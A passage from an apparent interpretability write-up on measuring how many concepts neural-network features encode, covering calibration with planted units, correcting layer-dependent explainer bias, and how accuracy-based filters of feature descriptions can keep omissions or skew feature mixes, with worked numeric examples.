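The controls also give the metric a scale. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) presents an index for image models that compares each of its three component scores with scores from data without meaningful structure, such as randomized data, before multiplying them. A text metric can use planted units similarly. Suppose descriptions of planted units with one concept list 1.4 concepts on average, and descriptions of planted units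 with two concepts list 1.9. If the real features in a layer average 1.6 and all have one or two concepts, about 40% of them have two, since 1.6 is two fifths of the way from 1.4 to 1.9. Without the planted units, a researcher might have taken the 1.6 at face value and estimated 60%.

Planting units in every layer also tests for invariance. In the earlier example of two equally polysemantic layers, the planted units could show that the explainer mentions both meanings of a two-meaning feature 90% of the time in the early layer and 50% in the late one. Dividing the observed shares by these rates removes the false difference, giving 20% for both layers (18%/0.9 and 10%/0.5).

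This correction works only if the planted units resemble the real ones. The explainer did worse in the late layer because second meanings were rarer there. If the researcher plants only equal mixtures, the explainer might find both meanings 90% of the time in both layers, and the correction would leave the false difference in place. Since nobody knows the true mixtures in advance, a careful researcher would plant mixtures with several ratios and report the range of corrected results.

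### Does filtering by accuracy help?

Discarding descriptions with low accuracy scores before computing the text metric helps with only some of these problems. Explainers often write vague or invented descriptions for features with no clear pattern, and these can badly distort word and concept counts. The filter removes many of them but does little about meanings missing from the descriptions that remain.

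The invented feature for Los Angeles and Socrates shows why. It activates on 0.01% of tokens, and 90% of those activations are on Los Angeles. Suppose that proper nouns make up 5% of all tokens and that a perfect scorer applies each description to a large random sample of tokens.

| Description | Listed concepts | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles or Socrates | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
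| Los Angeles | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Proper nouns | 1 | 0.98 | 0.004 |

A filter that requires a balanced accuracy of 0.9 keeps all three descriptions, including two with the wrong number of concepts. An F1 filter rejects the umbrella label by a wide margin, because almost no proper nouns activate the feature. But it keeps the description that omits Socrates unless the threshold is above 0.95, and few real descriptions score that high. A score that passes the tests of Oikarinen and colleagues can therefore exclude descriptions that are too broad but still keep ones that omit a concept.

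Detection and fuzzing can miss large errors about how strongly a feature activates. For 80 synthetic features, Zhang and Wang made descriptions that swapped the inputs with high and medium activations. DAME scored the correct description above the swapped one for all 80 features, while scores based on yes-or-no judgments did so for at most 22. Filtering with DAME would be stricter about activation strength, but a description that omits a feature's second meaning can still pass.

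Filtering also changes the mix of features. If a layer has 200 features with two meanings and 800 with one, a filter that keeps 40% of the first group and 80% of the second leaves 80 two-meaning features and 640 others. Even with a perfect concept count, 11% of the remaining features would be polysemantic, when the layer's true share is 20%. A filter that affects layers differently could create a false trend with depth. Accuracy scores also vary so much between corpora, as van der Ben and colleagues found, that the same threshold may keep different features when the corpus changes.

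Researchers can correct some of these errors. They can look at the passages that activate a feature but don't fit its description, and have the explainer describe those separately. For the description "Los Angeles", the leftover passages would all be about Socrates, which would make the second meaning obvious. Researchers can also put planted units through the same filter to estimate what fraction of each kind of feature it removes. In the example, dividing the 80 and 640 remaining features by survival rates of 40% and 80% would recover the original counts of 200 and 800.
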